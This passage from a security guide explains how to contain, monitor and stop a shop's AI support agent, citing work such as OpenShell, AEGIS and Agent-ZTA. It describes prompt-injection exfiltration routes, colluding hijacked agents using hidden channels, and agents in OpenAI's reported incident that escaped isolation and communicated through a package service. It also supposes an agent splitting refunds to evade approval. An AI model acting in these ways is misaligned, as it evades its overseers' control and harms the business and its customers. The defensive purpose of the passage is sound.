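Start-up time matters because the safest arrangement is a new sandbox for each case, so that hidden text or stolen data from one customer's case can't remain on disk for the next. If the shop handles 300 cases a day and each sandbox takes two seconds to start, the delays total ten minutes a day, but a customer waiting for an email won't notice two extra seconds. Start-up time matters more to a company that starts thousands of short coding tasks an hour. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave measured sandbox start-up more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's Vera processors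 as on a leading x86 processor, but this compares hardware, not types of sandbox.

The support agent doesn't run code that it writes, so a container with strict process restrictions is a defensible choice. The software that opens attachments should run in its own small virtual machine, because it processes files from strangers. An agent that writes and runs programs should also have a virtual machine. Where a rented cloud server can't run virtual machines, gVisor is a reasonable substitute.

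### Closing the routes out

Egress control starts with a sandbox that has no route to the internet or the company network. Its only connection leads to a proxy outside the sandbox, which refuses every destination that isn't on an allowlist. A proxy setting alone isn't enough, because an attacker's program can ignore it. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, therefore disables networking in Docker containers and gives virtual machines no network device, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. The sandbox reaches the proxy through a private channel.

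In a design like this, the proxy handles a request as follows:

1. A program in the sandbox asks to connect to a named host and port.
2. The proxy checks whether the list allows that program to use that destination. If no entry matches, it refuses.
3. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address itself. It rejects internal addresses that the list doesn't cover, because an attacker can make a harmless-looking name point to a company database or to the address where cloud providers issue credentials to their machines.
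4. It decrypts the request and compares it with the rules for that destination. It can allow a program to read from a service but not to write to it.
5. It adds any credential the service needs and forwards the request.

The address lookup has to happen outside the sandbox because a lookup can carry data. If a program looked up `order-48213-lamp.attacker.example`, the attacker's name server would receive the order details even if the proxy blocked the connection that followed.

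### Why an approved destination can still leak data

NVIDIA warns that every allowed destination is a potential path for taking data out. For example, the agent has to reach its model provider, where an attacker may also have an account. Code in the sandbox could use the attacker's API key to upload order records to that account, and a proxy that checks only the host name would let the upload through.

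The shop can prevent this by sending model calls through a gateway that removes any key it receives and attaches the shop's own. The gateway should also block file uploads and other functions the agent doesn't need. Ordinary model calls will still send customers' emails and order data to the provider, so the shop depends on the provider's terms for storing them.

Read-only access can also leak data. When an agent looks up a parcel on a courier's website, it sends a parcel number, and a hijacked agent could send a customer's address instead. The gateway should take the number from the order database, not from the agent.

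Replies are the hardest case, because the person who wrote the malicious email is also the approved recipient. No egress list can distinguish that person from an honest customer, so the shop has to limit what the agent can look up to ensure a reply can reveal at most one order.

### An egress list for the support agent

The support agent's sandbox needs only four destinations, all of them inside the company:

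| Destination | Why the agent needs it | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | To choose its next step and write replies | Calls to the approved model only |
| Tool gateway | To read the email and order, request refunds, send replies and consult the parcel agent | Approved tools only, subject to the refund policy |
| Authorisation server | To obtain a token for each case | Token requests only, with no access to administration pages |
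| Log collector | To record what the agent read before each call | New entries only |

Each gateway has its own list of allowed connections. The model gateway may connect to the model provider. The tool gateway may connect to the case system, order database, refund service, mail server and parcel agent. Of these, only the refund service may contact the payment provider. An attacker who takes over the model gateway still has no connection to the payment system.

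The sandbox's list of allowed destinations should leave out several that developers might add for convenience. The agent doesn't need access to the web. If a customer links to a photograph of her broken lamp, opening the link could send data to whoever runs the site, so the shop can ask her to attach the picture instead. The agent also doesn't need a source of software packages, because the shop can install everything it uses before the sandbox starts. It should have no connection to other support sandboxes.

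A missing allowlist entry will sometimes block legitimate work. The proxy's log of refused requests shows which destination the program tried to reach, and an administrator can decide whether to add it. OpenShell can also ask an operator to approve a new destination while the agent is running. That approval lasts until someone deletes the sandbox, so a hasty one can leave the agent with access it shouldn't have. Creating a new sandbox for each case and deleting it when the case ends would limit each approval to that case.

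### Shared services are part of the boundary

Two sandboxes with no connection to each other can still exchange data if both can read from and write to the same service. A sandbox without internet access can still reach the internet if it can take control of a service that has it. The boundary around an agent therefore includes every service the agent can reach, directly or through other services.

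OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which an internally hosted package service with internet access became the way out of isolated test environments. The most important remedy is a set of network-wide controls that OpenAI says it has built to ensure that a single compromised workload or supporting service doesn't, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks.

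OpenAI set out the individual changes in its technical report. A much smaller company could adapt them like this:

| OpenAI's remedy | Equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|
| High-risk workloads get no direct or indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for specific needs | No service that the support sandbox can reach has general internet access |
| High-risk or untrusted code runs in virtual machines | The attachment software runs in a small virtual machine |
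| Two separate layers limit network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster | A firewall repeats the proxy's limits |
| Workloads and services can't change their own network limits or create new routes out | The accounts that run the agent and gateways can't edit firewall rules |
| OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the supporting services that workloads can still reach | The shop gives the agent its own copy of a service, or removes the service |

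OpenAI designed these measures for research systems that run very capable models, sometimes with reduced safeguards. The shop's agent poses a smaller risk, but most of the equivalent measures are easy to adopt because they remove connections the agent never needed. OpenAI described several of the changes as still in progress in August, so they are better evidence of what it now considers necessary than of what works.

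Using two network layers adds protection only if one can keep working when the other fails. If one administrator's password controls both the proxy and the firewall, or if they run the same software with the same flaw, an attacker may be able to use that one password or flaw to get past both. The shop could let the support team manage the proxy's list and give someone else control of the firewall.

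Forrester similarly concluded from the incident that a trusted development service can connect environments their owners consider separate. It advises security teams to map these indirect paths. The shop can do this by drawing an arrow for every permitted connection and following the arrows outward from the sandbox. It might find that the log collector sends copies of the logs to a monitoring company over the internet. An attacker who took over the collector could use the same connection, even though the sandbox itself has no route out.

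### Rules for mirrors, caches, log collectors and gateways

These services need different rules because data has to move through them in different directions.

| Service | What agents may do | Internet access | Separate instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Read approved packages | None; a separate import job downloads new ones | One for agents and another for the company's own software builds |
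| Cache | Read pages already stored | None; a separate program fetches approved pages | One for each group of agents that may share data |
| Log collector | Add entries, but never read, change or delete them | None; a separate program forwards copies | One for production and one for tests |
| Gateway | Send requests in a fixed format, but never change its settings | Named destinations only | Separate gateways for models and tools, and for production and tests |

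A package mirror stores copies of software that programs would otherwise download from the internet. The mirror usually fetches missing packages on request, which requires a permanent internet connection. It's safer to have an import job download packages from an approved list, check them and copy them to the mirror. The job shuts down afterwards, and the mirror has no internet route of its own. Developers then have to wait for new packages, sometimes including urgent security fixes, so somebody must be able to start the job at short notice.

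If a cache fetches and stores whatever an agent requests, the agent can send data out in the web address and leave a copy in the cache for another agent to find. A cache that contains only pages chosen in advance avoids both problems, but it's useless for open-ended research. OpenAI can still allow live fetching case by case for research workloads outside its high-risk group, under the same security controls.

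Agents have to write to a log collector, so the rule against writing can't apply there. The safeguard is that they can't read from it. The collector should return only a short confirmation, and employees should read the entries through a separate system. Log entries can contain an attacker's text, so if another AI agent summarises the logs, it needs its own sandbox.

Gateways have to carry traffic both ways, since the agent needs the results of its calls. They should discard the content of each request after handling it, apart from the copy they send to the record store, so that one agent can't leave a message for another. A firewall outside the gateway should enforce the list of destinations the gateway can reach. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the gateway can change the list.

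"One-way" also needs a precise meaning in the other services, because an ordinary network connection carries data in both directions even if only one side can open it. The shop therefore has to restrict what the response contains as well as who may start the connection. Some industrial and military sites use data diodes, which physically transmit in only one direction, but these would be excessive for customer emails.

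Running separate instances adds maintenance work to a self-hosted system. The shop can reduce this work by first removing the services its support agent doesn't need. The agent doesn't need a package mirror or web cache, so the shop only has to protect the log collector, gateways and authorisation server.

### OpenShell and the Open Agent Safety Platform

OpenShell combines many of these controls in a single runtime. NVIDIA calls its control plane, which manages sandboxes and policies, the "gateway". This can be confusing because the proxy that checks outgoing requests belongs to a different component, the supervisor. NVIDIA says the supervisor runs completely separately from the sandbox. Its earlier documentation, *Sandbox Compute Drivers*, described the supervisor as running inside the sandbox workload, so companies with older installations should check which design they have.

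| What OpenShell controls | Where it enforces the rule | Can an operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Network destinations and requests | The supervisor's proxy | Yes |
| Credentials for outside services | The supervisor, which replaces a placeholder with the real key | Yes |
| Files | The kernel, through Landlock | No, this requires a new sandbox |
| Administrator rights and dangerous system calls | The kernel, through seccomp and an account without special privileges | No, this requires a new sandbox |

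The placeholder arrangement is a form of credential broker. Operators can choose containers or small virtual machines for the sandbox itself.

NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates the default refusal and then adds a read-only rule. A simplified rule of that kind for the shop's parcel agent might be:

```yaml
network_policies:
  courier_records:
    endpoints:
      - host: courier-records.shop.example
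        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
    binaries:
      - path: /app/parcel-agent
```

Without the `enforcement` line, OpenShell only logs violations of request rules and forwards the traffic anyway, which is useful for testing a new rule but doesn't protect anything. Without the `protocol` line, OpenShell checks the destination but allows any kind of web request. The last line limits the rule to one program, which OpenShell identifies by a cryptographic fingerprint taken at first use. If the parcel agent were a Python script, the listed program would have to be the Python interpreter, and an attacker's script running in the same interpreter could use the rule too.

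On Kubernetes, OpenShell's outer network barrier depends on a separate network plugin to enforce the cluster's rules. If the plugin ignores them, a company loses that second layer even though nothing in OpenShell has changed. The company should therefore try to open a direct connection from inside a test sandbox before relying on the barrier.

OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within a limit set by the organisation. If they don't, it can identify a specific action that exceeds the limit. This helps a reviewer who might overlook the combined effect of several rules. But the prover can't determine whether the limit itself is sensible, or what an approved service does with the data it receives.

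NVIDIA (2026) announced the Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026, a reference design that adds monitoring in separate hardware. OpenShell runs on the server's main processor. A second system, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4 card, which handles network traffic with its own processor. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD systems, the card is on the server's only path to the model. Sentry can observe the traffic and enforce policy there even if an attacker has taken over the server's operating system. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation.

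Cutting the connection to the model prevents the agent from choosing another step, but it doesn't stop an attacker's program that is already running and doesn't need the model, so the egress rules still have to contain that program. Sentry also requires NVIDIA's hardware, whereas OpenShell is open source and supports local, cloud and air-gapped systems. An organization that sends its model calls to an outside provider could use OpenShell without the rest of the platform and add an ordinary firewall on a separate machine as the second layer.

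## Detecting misuse and stopping an agent

An agent that stays inside its sandbox and follows its refund policy can still pay the wrong person, and a flaw in the sandbox or the policy could let it pay out far more. So the shop has to notice misuse while the agent is working and plan in advance how to stop the agent. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI systems can do.

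### What to record for each action

Detection and investigation both depend on records. For the €60 refund on order 48213, the entry could contain:

| Field | Example | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Employee 27, or the agent's registered owner if no employee was involved | Find out whose authority the agent used |
| Agent | Permanent name, program and model versions, sandbox number | Tell ten copies of the same program apart |
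| Task | Case 7391, a damage complaint | Compare the action with its purpose |
| Request | Refund €60, the time, and references to every text the model had read | Search those texts for hidden instructions |
| Decision | Allowed, the rule and policy version, a daily total of €1,240 before payment | Repeat the decision with the same facts |
| Result | Payment reference or error message | Trace the money and try to recover it |

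The gateway should write the log entry, because a hijacked agent could omit or falsify its own. It should store the request and decision before it sends the payment, and add the result afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, staff will find an entry without a result and can check with the payment service whether the money went out.

The record should also include refused calls. One refusal may come from a mistyped order number, but forty refusals in a minute, all for other customers' orders, suggest that somebody is testing what the agent can access.

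Many models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This can give investigators useful leads, but the shop shouldn't treat it as proof of why the agent made a payment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work by Anthropic scientists, which found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's actual motives or goals.

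### Making changes to the record visible

A hash chain makes later changes to the record detectable. A cryptographic hash function, written H below, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. The record store calculates a fingerprint for each entry *e* from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

The symbol ‖ means the two are joined. If someone changes a €95 refund to €5 in entry 200, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one no longer match.

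An attacker who controls the record store can alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints to hide the change. If the shop sends the newest fingerprint every minute to a separate system with different administrators, the attacker can rewrite only the last minute's entries without causing a mismatch. The outside copy also reveals deletion of the newest entries, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the shorter chain is still valid.

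Microsoft recommends keeping evidence in immutable storage, which blocks changes and deletions for a set period. A hash chain reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, so the two work well together.

Neither method can detect an action that the gateway never recorded. The shop should therefore compare the payment provider's statement with its own record every night. A payment without a matching entry suggests that a program bypassed the gateway or the gateway failed to log a call.

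### The privacy problem

A complete record copies customers' letters into another database. The letters contain names and addresses, and sometimes private details, such as a customer's explanation that the lamp fell during her mother's illness. The record also includes the times of employees' approvals, which a manager could use to rank them by speed.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what they need and keep it no longer than necessary. Customers can often ask companies to delete their data. But in a simple hash chain, deleting a letter makes its entry impossible to verify.

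The shop can solve this by encrypting each letter with its own key, storing it separately, and keeping only a fingerprint of the encrypted letter in the chain. To delete the letter, the shop destroys the key and the encrypted text, and the chain remains valid. A fingerprint of unencrypted data, such as a telephone number, would be less safe because an attacker could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

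According to Security Magazine, a joint cybersecurity advisory recommends keeping critical log data for at least a year. The shop might keep the structured entries that long but delete the letters after 90 days unless a case is under investigation. If the shop discovered an attack five months after it happened, it could still trace the payments but would no longer have the letters whose hidden text caused them. Investigators should have to give a reason for opening a letter, and the system should log that access.

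### Checking an agent's behaviour against its task

A person or program has to examine the records while there is still time to act. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, November 2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that does this automatically on high-performance computing clusters, where many researchers share storage and processors. An agent there runs under a researcher's account and can open files from all her projects, even if its task concerns only one.

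The researchers built four attacks on such an agent:

- An attacker hides instructions in a shared data file, such as the header of a telescope image.
- Another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder on the same machine.
- A compromised tool returns instructions along with its results.
- Two hijacked agents cooperate. One copies sensitive data to a shared location, and the other collects it and sends it out through its encrypted connection to the model provider.

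AEGIS works in five steps:

1. A constraint manager creates a profile of what the task requires: permitted files, network destinations and tools, limits on data volume and running time, and rules about sharing data with other agents. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. The manager signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so that an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
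2. A monitor on each machine observes six system calls, which programs use to open, read and write files, connect to other machines, send data and start other programs. It relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, so it doesn't need the agent's cooperation.
3. Once a second by default, the monitor sends a signed report of this activity to a central verifier.
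4. The verifier compares the report with the profile. It also issues random challenges to prevent delayed reporting, and tracks which agents have used which files. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards, the verifier raises an alert about a possible hidden channel.
5. An enforcer instructs Slurm, the cluster's job scheduler, to respond according to the severity of the violation.

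The shop could grade its responses in a similar way:

| Severity | AEGIS response | Equivalent for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory | Allow only one tool call a minute |
| Moderate | Withdraw its access to shared files | Withdraw the refund tool but allow order lookups |
| Severe | Suspend the job | Freeze the sandbox and hold all calls |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials | End the sandbox and revoke its credentials, after copying the evidence |

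Because the profile lists what is allowed, an attacker gains little by rewording the malicious instruction. The agent still has to open a forbidden file or contact an unlisted destination, and the verifier can detect that.

### What the AEGIS tests measured

On a 256-core server, AEGIS detected all four attacks in each of three trials. The median delay at the default one-second interval was about 500 milliseconds. This largely reflects the timing of the test, since the researchers launched each attack halfway through an interval. Other intervals gave proportional results:

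| Time between reports | Median delay before detection | Verifier's processor use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 50 milliseconds | 0.44% |
| 1 second | 500 milliseconds | 0.04% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.004% |

At the one-second interval, the median amount of data that left the system before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is a tiny part of a scientific data set, but a password or payment key can fit into 50 bytes.

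The processor figures cover only the verifier. The monitor adds its own overhead, which in the worst cases reached 28% for a program that only read files and 4% for one that only opened network connections. In a separate controlled study with a mixed workload, overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4% with 500.

In an ablation test, the researchers switched off AEGIS's specialised checks one at a time. AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when it ran without the data-volume limits, the check for sensitive files, the check for hidden channels, or the list of known injection phrases. With only rules about file paths, it caught none. The phrase list is off by default, so a default installation would have caught three of the four attacks in this test. An attacker can also evade the list by rewording the injection, a weakness Li and colleagues criticise in other defences.

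AEGIS was compared with four simpler defences on the same attacks. A data-leak filter, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two attacks, while software that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions in six workflows. This is encouraging, but a system with a 1% false-alarm rate would also raise none about two times in three. If the support agent made 1,500 tool calls a day, that rate would produce about 15 false alarms a day.

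The researchers designed both the attacks and the workloads, so the results don't show how AEGIS would perform against attackers who know how it works. Its protection also depends on the accuracy of the profile. If the profile mistakenly permits access to another project's files, AEGIS won't treat reading them as a violation. Li and colleagues recommend human review of profiles for high-security uses. They also acknowledge that AEGIS detects an attack only after the first harmful step, and that it depends on a trustworthy kernel, monitor and scheduler.

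System calls don't reveal the amount of a refund, so the shop's tool gateway could instead enforce a profile for each case, such as one order, one refund of up to €60, and one reply to the original sender.

### When one agent in a chain is compromised

AEGIS can end a hijacked agent's job, but the agent may already have passed work to others. If the support agent asks the parcel agent about a delivery, the parcel agent's token stays valid even if an attacker hijacks the support agent a minute later. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose rules for this situation. Their November 2026 model distinguishes the authority an agent has received, D, from the authority it may currently use, E:

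E = D ∩ C ∩ K

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to all three sets. C contains the actions allowed by the affected work's current mode, which can be normal, restricted or "jail". K contains the actions that policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and any relevant agents above it in the chain. A security event can therefore reduce an agent's authority, but nothing can raise it above D.

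Suppose the parcel agent is allowed to read a delivery record and redirect the parcel, and a monitor reports that the support agent is behaving abnormally. The policy might count this report against redirecting parcels but not against reading records. The decision point would then refuse a redirection but still let the parcel agent read the record, without changing the parcel agent's token.

An event at one agent can also affect agents higher in the chain. If the parcel agent reads a courier's note that contains hidden instructions, a monitor can report this, and the decision point can put case 7391 into jail mode. The support agent can then no longer issue a refund in that case, because it might be acting on a poisoned answer from the parcel agent, but it can continue with other cases. If a required report about an agent's condition is missing or too old, the decision point refuses the action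 by default.

Khan and Syed state five security properties, argue for them from the definitions, and work through six example decisions. The property that E never exceeds D, for example, follows directly from the formula. They didn't test a working system, so the paper provides a clear specification to check an implementation against, but no evidence of how many attacks the rules would contain or how much legitimate work they would block. The model also depends on another system to detect the compromise, can't cancel an action already in progress, and needs a real sandbox for jail mode to isolate the agent's code.

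The researchers concede that a general policy engine could apply the same restrictions if it received information about the whole chain. The shop could therefore start by adding one rule to its existing policy that refuses refunds whenever an agent involved in the case has triggered a security alert.

### Who may stop an agent, and when

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The NSA is the National Security Agency. The guidance contains ten practices in five stages:

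| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

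The technical controls include single-use infrastructure, a written policy that is enforced automatically, and ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. The agencies also advise organisations to find the places where agents could store something for later or communicate without permission, and to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. To prepare their staff, organisations should run drills, define severity levels, and open a channel for reports from outsiders. The shop could give its payment provider an address for reporting unusual refunds, since the provider may notice them first.

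The guidance defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count as uninstructed, because an attacker instructed the agent. So if the agent issued two €65 refunds on its own initiative to avoid an approval, that could count as a control incident, but twenty refunds caused by a malicious email would not. Staff often can't determine the cause in the first few minutes, so the shop should use the same stopping procedure in both cases.

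*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the federal guidance calls for shutdown policies and for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The guidance also cautions against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. But Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their testing environments because of the volume of data.

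More detailed guidance is still to come. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists monitoring, evidence collection and an update to its general incident-response guidelines among the areas for future work.

After its July 2026 incident, OpenAI adopted a firmer rule for the most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. In August 2026, Fortune reported that the monitoring tools were designed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass between detection and the pause. OpenAI aims to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

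Half an hour is too long to wait before pausing an agent that can pay out money every second. The shop should pause the support agent automatically after a severe alert, then give an employee 30 minutes to decide whether to resume it. A false alarm would only delay some refunds, while pausing a large training run can waste expensive computing time.

The authority to pause an agent has to be in place before an alert. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the agency urged advance authorisation against a related threat, attackers who use their own AI agents. CISA warns in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that these agents increase the speed and scale of intrusions.

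### The order of a stop

For the support agent, a full stop should proceed as follows:

1. **Pause.** The gateways hold all new calls from the agent, and the operating system freezes its sandbox without deleting it. A payment already sent may still go through.
2. **Revoke tokens.** The issuer stops renewing the agent's credentials, and the authorisation server cancels its task tokens and any tokens that other agents obtained from them.
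3. **Cut network access.** A firewall outside the sandbox closes existing connections and blocks new ones, because a connection that is already open may survive the revocation.
4. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the sandbox's memory and disk, the gateway logs and the policy in force, and record a fingerprint of each copy.
5. **Undo.** Staff use the records to list every completed action. They cancel payments that haven't settled, replace exposed passwords, and remove the malicious text from the systems the agent reads. They can't recall an email, so they may have to notify the customers whose data it contained.
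6. **Restart.** The shop repairs the weakness and tests the agent with the original malicious message. It then creates a new sandbox with new credentials and lower limits.

NIST, NSA and CISA place evidence collection before shutdown. Freezing the sandbox largely resolves the conflict between these steps because it stops the agent but preserves its memory. Ending the process immediately would erase the text in the model's context unless a gateway had kept a copy.

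The advisory described by Security Magazine also warns that limiting the affected systems too early can alert an attacker, who may then change tactics. Changing passwords may not help if the attacker has several sets of credentials. A company may have reason to watch a quiet intruder for longer, but the shop loses money while a hijacked payment agent keeps working, so it should pause the agent first and then search for any other access the attacker has.

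Restarting too soon is also risky. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a compromised package service and resumed its evaluations before those leading the response knew that agents had been using the service as a message board. The agents soon found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon Web Services customers, recommends listing an AI system's service accounts, API keys and delegation tokens before an incident. He also recommends preparing a decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without interrupting its business and the consequences of doing nothing. For the shop, the tree could begin with whether the agent can move money. If it can, the first step is always to pause the agent.

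### Why a revoked token may still work

A service can verify a signed token without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast, and it still works if the authorisation server fails. But if a token expires at 10:05 and someone revokes it at 10:01, the refund service accepts it until 10:05 because it doesn't check with the authorisation server.

The shop can shorten this delay in several ways:

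| Method | Remaining delay | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tokens with shorter lives | Up to the new lifetime | More requests to the authorisation server |
| Ask the authorisation server about each token before each action | Usually a fraction of a second | Refunds stop if the server is unavailable |
| Send every service a list of revoked tokens | Until the list arrives | Every service must support the list |
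| Block the agent at the gateway | Until the order reaches every gateway | It doesn't affect calls that bypass the gateway |

If a service stores the authorisation server's answers for five minutes to save time, a revoked token can keep working there for up to five minutes. Revoking the support agent's token also doesn't automatically cancel the one that the parcel agent obtained from it, so the authorisation server has to record which tokens came from which.

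For payments, the refund service should check each token with the authorisation server, and the shop should also block the agent at the gateway. An order lookup reveals less, so a short-lived token without the extra check may be enough.

### How much a delay can cost

The amount at risk depends on how fast the agent can spend and how long it can continue:

Loss = refunds per second × amount × (seconds to detect + seconds of token life left)

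Suppose a flaw in the shop's policy lets a hijacked agent issue one €100 refund every second. The shop needs 60 seconds to detect the problem, and the token remains valid for another 300 seconds:

1 × €100 × (60 + 300) = €36,000

Changing one condition at a time produces these results:

| Change | Calculation | Amount at risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | €100 × 360 | €36,000 |
| The shop detects the problem in half a second | €100 × 300.5 | €30,050 |
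| The refund service checks for revocation before each payment | €100 × 60 | €6,000 |
| The refund service enforces a daily cap of €2,000 | The smaller of €36,000 and €2,000 | €2,000 |

Nearly instant detection saves less than €6,000 here, because most of the loss occurs during the token's remaining life. The cap stops the payments after 20 seconds, before anyone has noticed the attack. It works only if the agent can't change it and the refund service counts every payment, including those made by other copies of the agent. An attack that starts shortly before midnight could use two days' caps and cost €4,000.

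Once an attacker has used up the daily cap, every later refund that day has to wait for an employee, including refunds to honest customers. The shop could add a smaller hourly cap, so that an attack exhausts only part of the daily cap before staff can respond.

A cap does little to stop someone who steals small amounts over a long time. One fraudulent €95 refund a day stays well below the €2,000 limit, but over 300 days it costs the shop €28,500. To find that kind of theft, the shop has to compare records across months and look for patterns, such as the same photograph of a broken lamp in several customers' complaints.

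## Judging whether the protections work

A company can install every control described so far and still have one that doesn't work. A misspelt policy rule or a forgotten payment key causes no trouble until someone exploits it. Published checklists help a company find missing controls, but it has to test the installed ones to find any that are broken.

### Anthropic's guide and its three tiers

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a guide for companies that deploy agents. The guide sorts security controls into three tiers and describes an eight-phase workflow for introducing them.

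The guide names its three tiers Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, while the announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, from the data-security vendor Varonis, repeats the announcement's names. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) quotes the guide's forecast, "Expect the Advanced tier to become Enterprise standard", with Enterprise in turn becoming Foundation. The forecast makes sense only with the guide's names, which Sprinto's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents* also reports, so those are the right ones. Because "Advanced" is the top tier in the guide but the middle one in the announcement, a supplier that claims to meet it should list the actual controls.

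Pomerium, which sells access-control software, summarises the tiers. Some of its entries are:

| Area | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Managed certificates, with both sides of a connection proving who they are | Keys in security hardware |
| Access | Fixed roles, with everything else denied | Decisions that consider circumstances such as time and data sensitivity | A new decision for every action |
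| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects data even while programs use it |
| Response | Alert thresholds and human triage | Learned patterns of behaviour and automatic containment | Automated response plans |

The shop's support agent spans more than one tier. Its gateway decides on every refund, which is an Advanced control, while its monitoring could start with simple thresholds. A small company can reasonably mix tiers like this because checking each refund costs little compared with special hardware.

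SuanNi, in *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, lists the eight phases of the workflow:

1. Agree on the requirements.
2. Manage risks from suppliers and software components.
3. Define what the agent may do.
4. Defend against prompt injection.
5. Protect access to tools.
6. Secure the agent's credentials.
7. Protect its memory.
8. Measure the results.

Anthropic recommends first measuring how long it takes a person to notice an anomaly and what share of alerts somebody investigates. The shop should write its tests when it defines what the agent may do, because a limit that nobody knows how to test is probably too vague to enforce.

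The guide is less clear about automatic responses. According to Pomerium, the guide leaves containment decisions to people, yet the guide's Enterprise tier includes automatic containment. The shop's automatic pause, followed by an employee's decision, satisfies both.

### Impossible or merely tedious?

Anthropic recommends asking whether each control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. AI lets attackers repeat a tedious step thousands of times with little effort, so obstacles that used to discourage people are now much less useful. Sprinto's examples of such obstacles include rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message. Anthropic prefers controls that remove a capability, for example by leaving no network path to use.

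Hardt (2026), in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, applies the question to Anthropic's own baseline of short-lived tokens. He argues that a shorter lifetime only makes theft more tedious. He recommends that the agent sign each request with a private key, as DPoP requires. AAuth, a protocol he advocates, is based on the same approach. He also objects that the guide treats the details of a call as input to check for errors, when they should be part of what the company authorises. The shop's single-order token already addresses that objection.

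The attack must be precisely defined before a reviewer can judge whether a protection makes it impossible or only slows it down. The shop's daily cap of €2,000 makes a loss of €36,000 in one day impossible, though it doesn't prevent a fraudulent refund. A limit on password guesses, by contrast, only slows the attacker down. A reviewer who dismissed every limit as friction would reject the cap, which is one of the shop's best protections.

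### What Howard and Connelly make of the guide

In *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, Rick Howard (2026), who has written a book on cybersecurity principles, accepts the guide's engineering but little else. He complains that it names no authors and cites no sources. The guide traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to NIST's 2020 publication, leaving out least privilege, the Jericho Forum and Kindervag.

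Howard also disputes the guide's claim that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. Civilian agencies had to meet a set of initial objectives by 2024, and the Department of Defense requires its components to carry out 91 specific activities by 2027, but an agency can meet either requirement without having a mature system. Defense components must meet further objectives by 2032.

Howard also complains that the guide is a commercial for its publisher's product. Its implementation chapter adds tips about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to long-established security practices without crediting the people who developed them.

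Sean Connelly, a co-author of NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, recommended the guide for its support of least agency and singled out its question about impossible and tedious attacks. Howard agrees on both points. He considers least agency an extension of least privilege and thinks the question is the most useful thing in the guide. He also calls the guide's list of threats and its tiered controls competent.

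He doubts that attackers have unlimited patience, because computation costs money and his experiments with Claude Code regularly run into usage limits. He concedes, though, that assuming unlimited patience is probably accurate enough for now. Suppose each malicious email costs an attacker 10 cents and one in 500 succeeds. Each success then costs €50 on average, which is worth paying for a €95 refund but not for a €40 one. Friction can deter a thief after small refunds, but not someone willing to spend more to get customer data.

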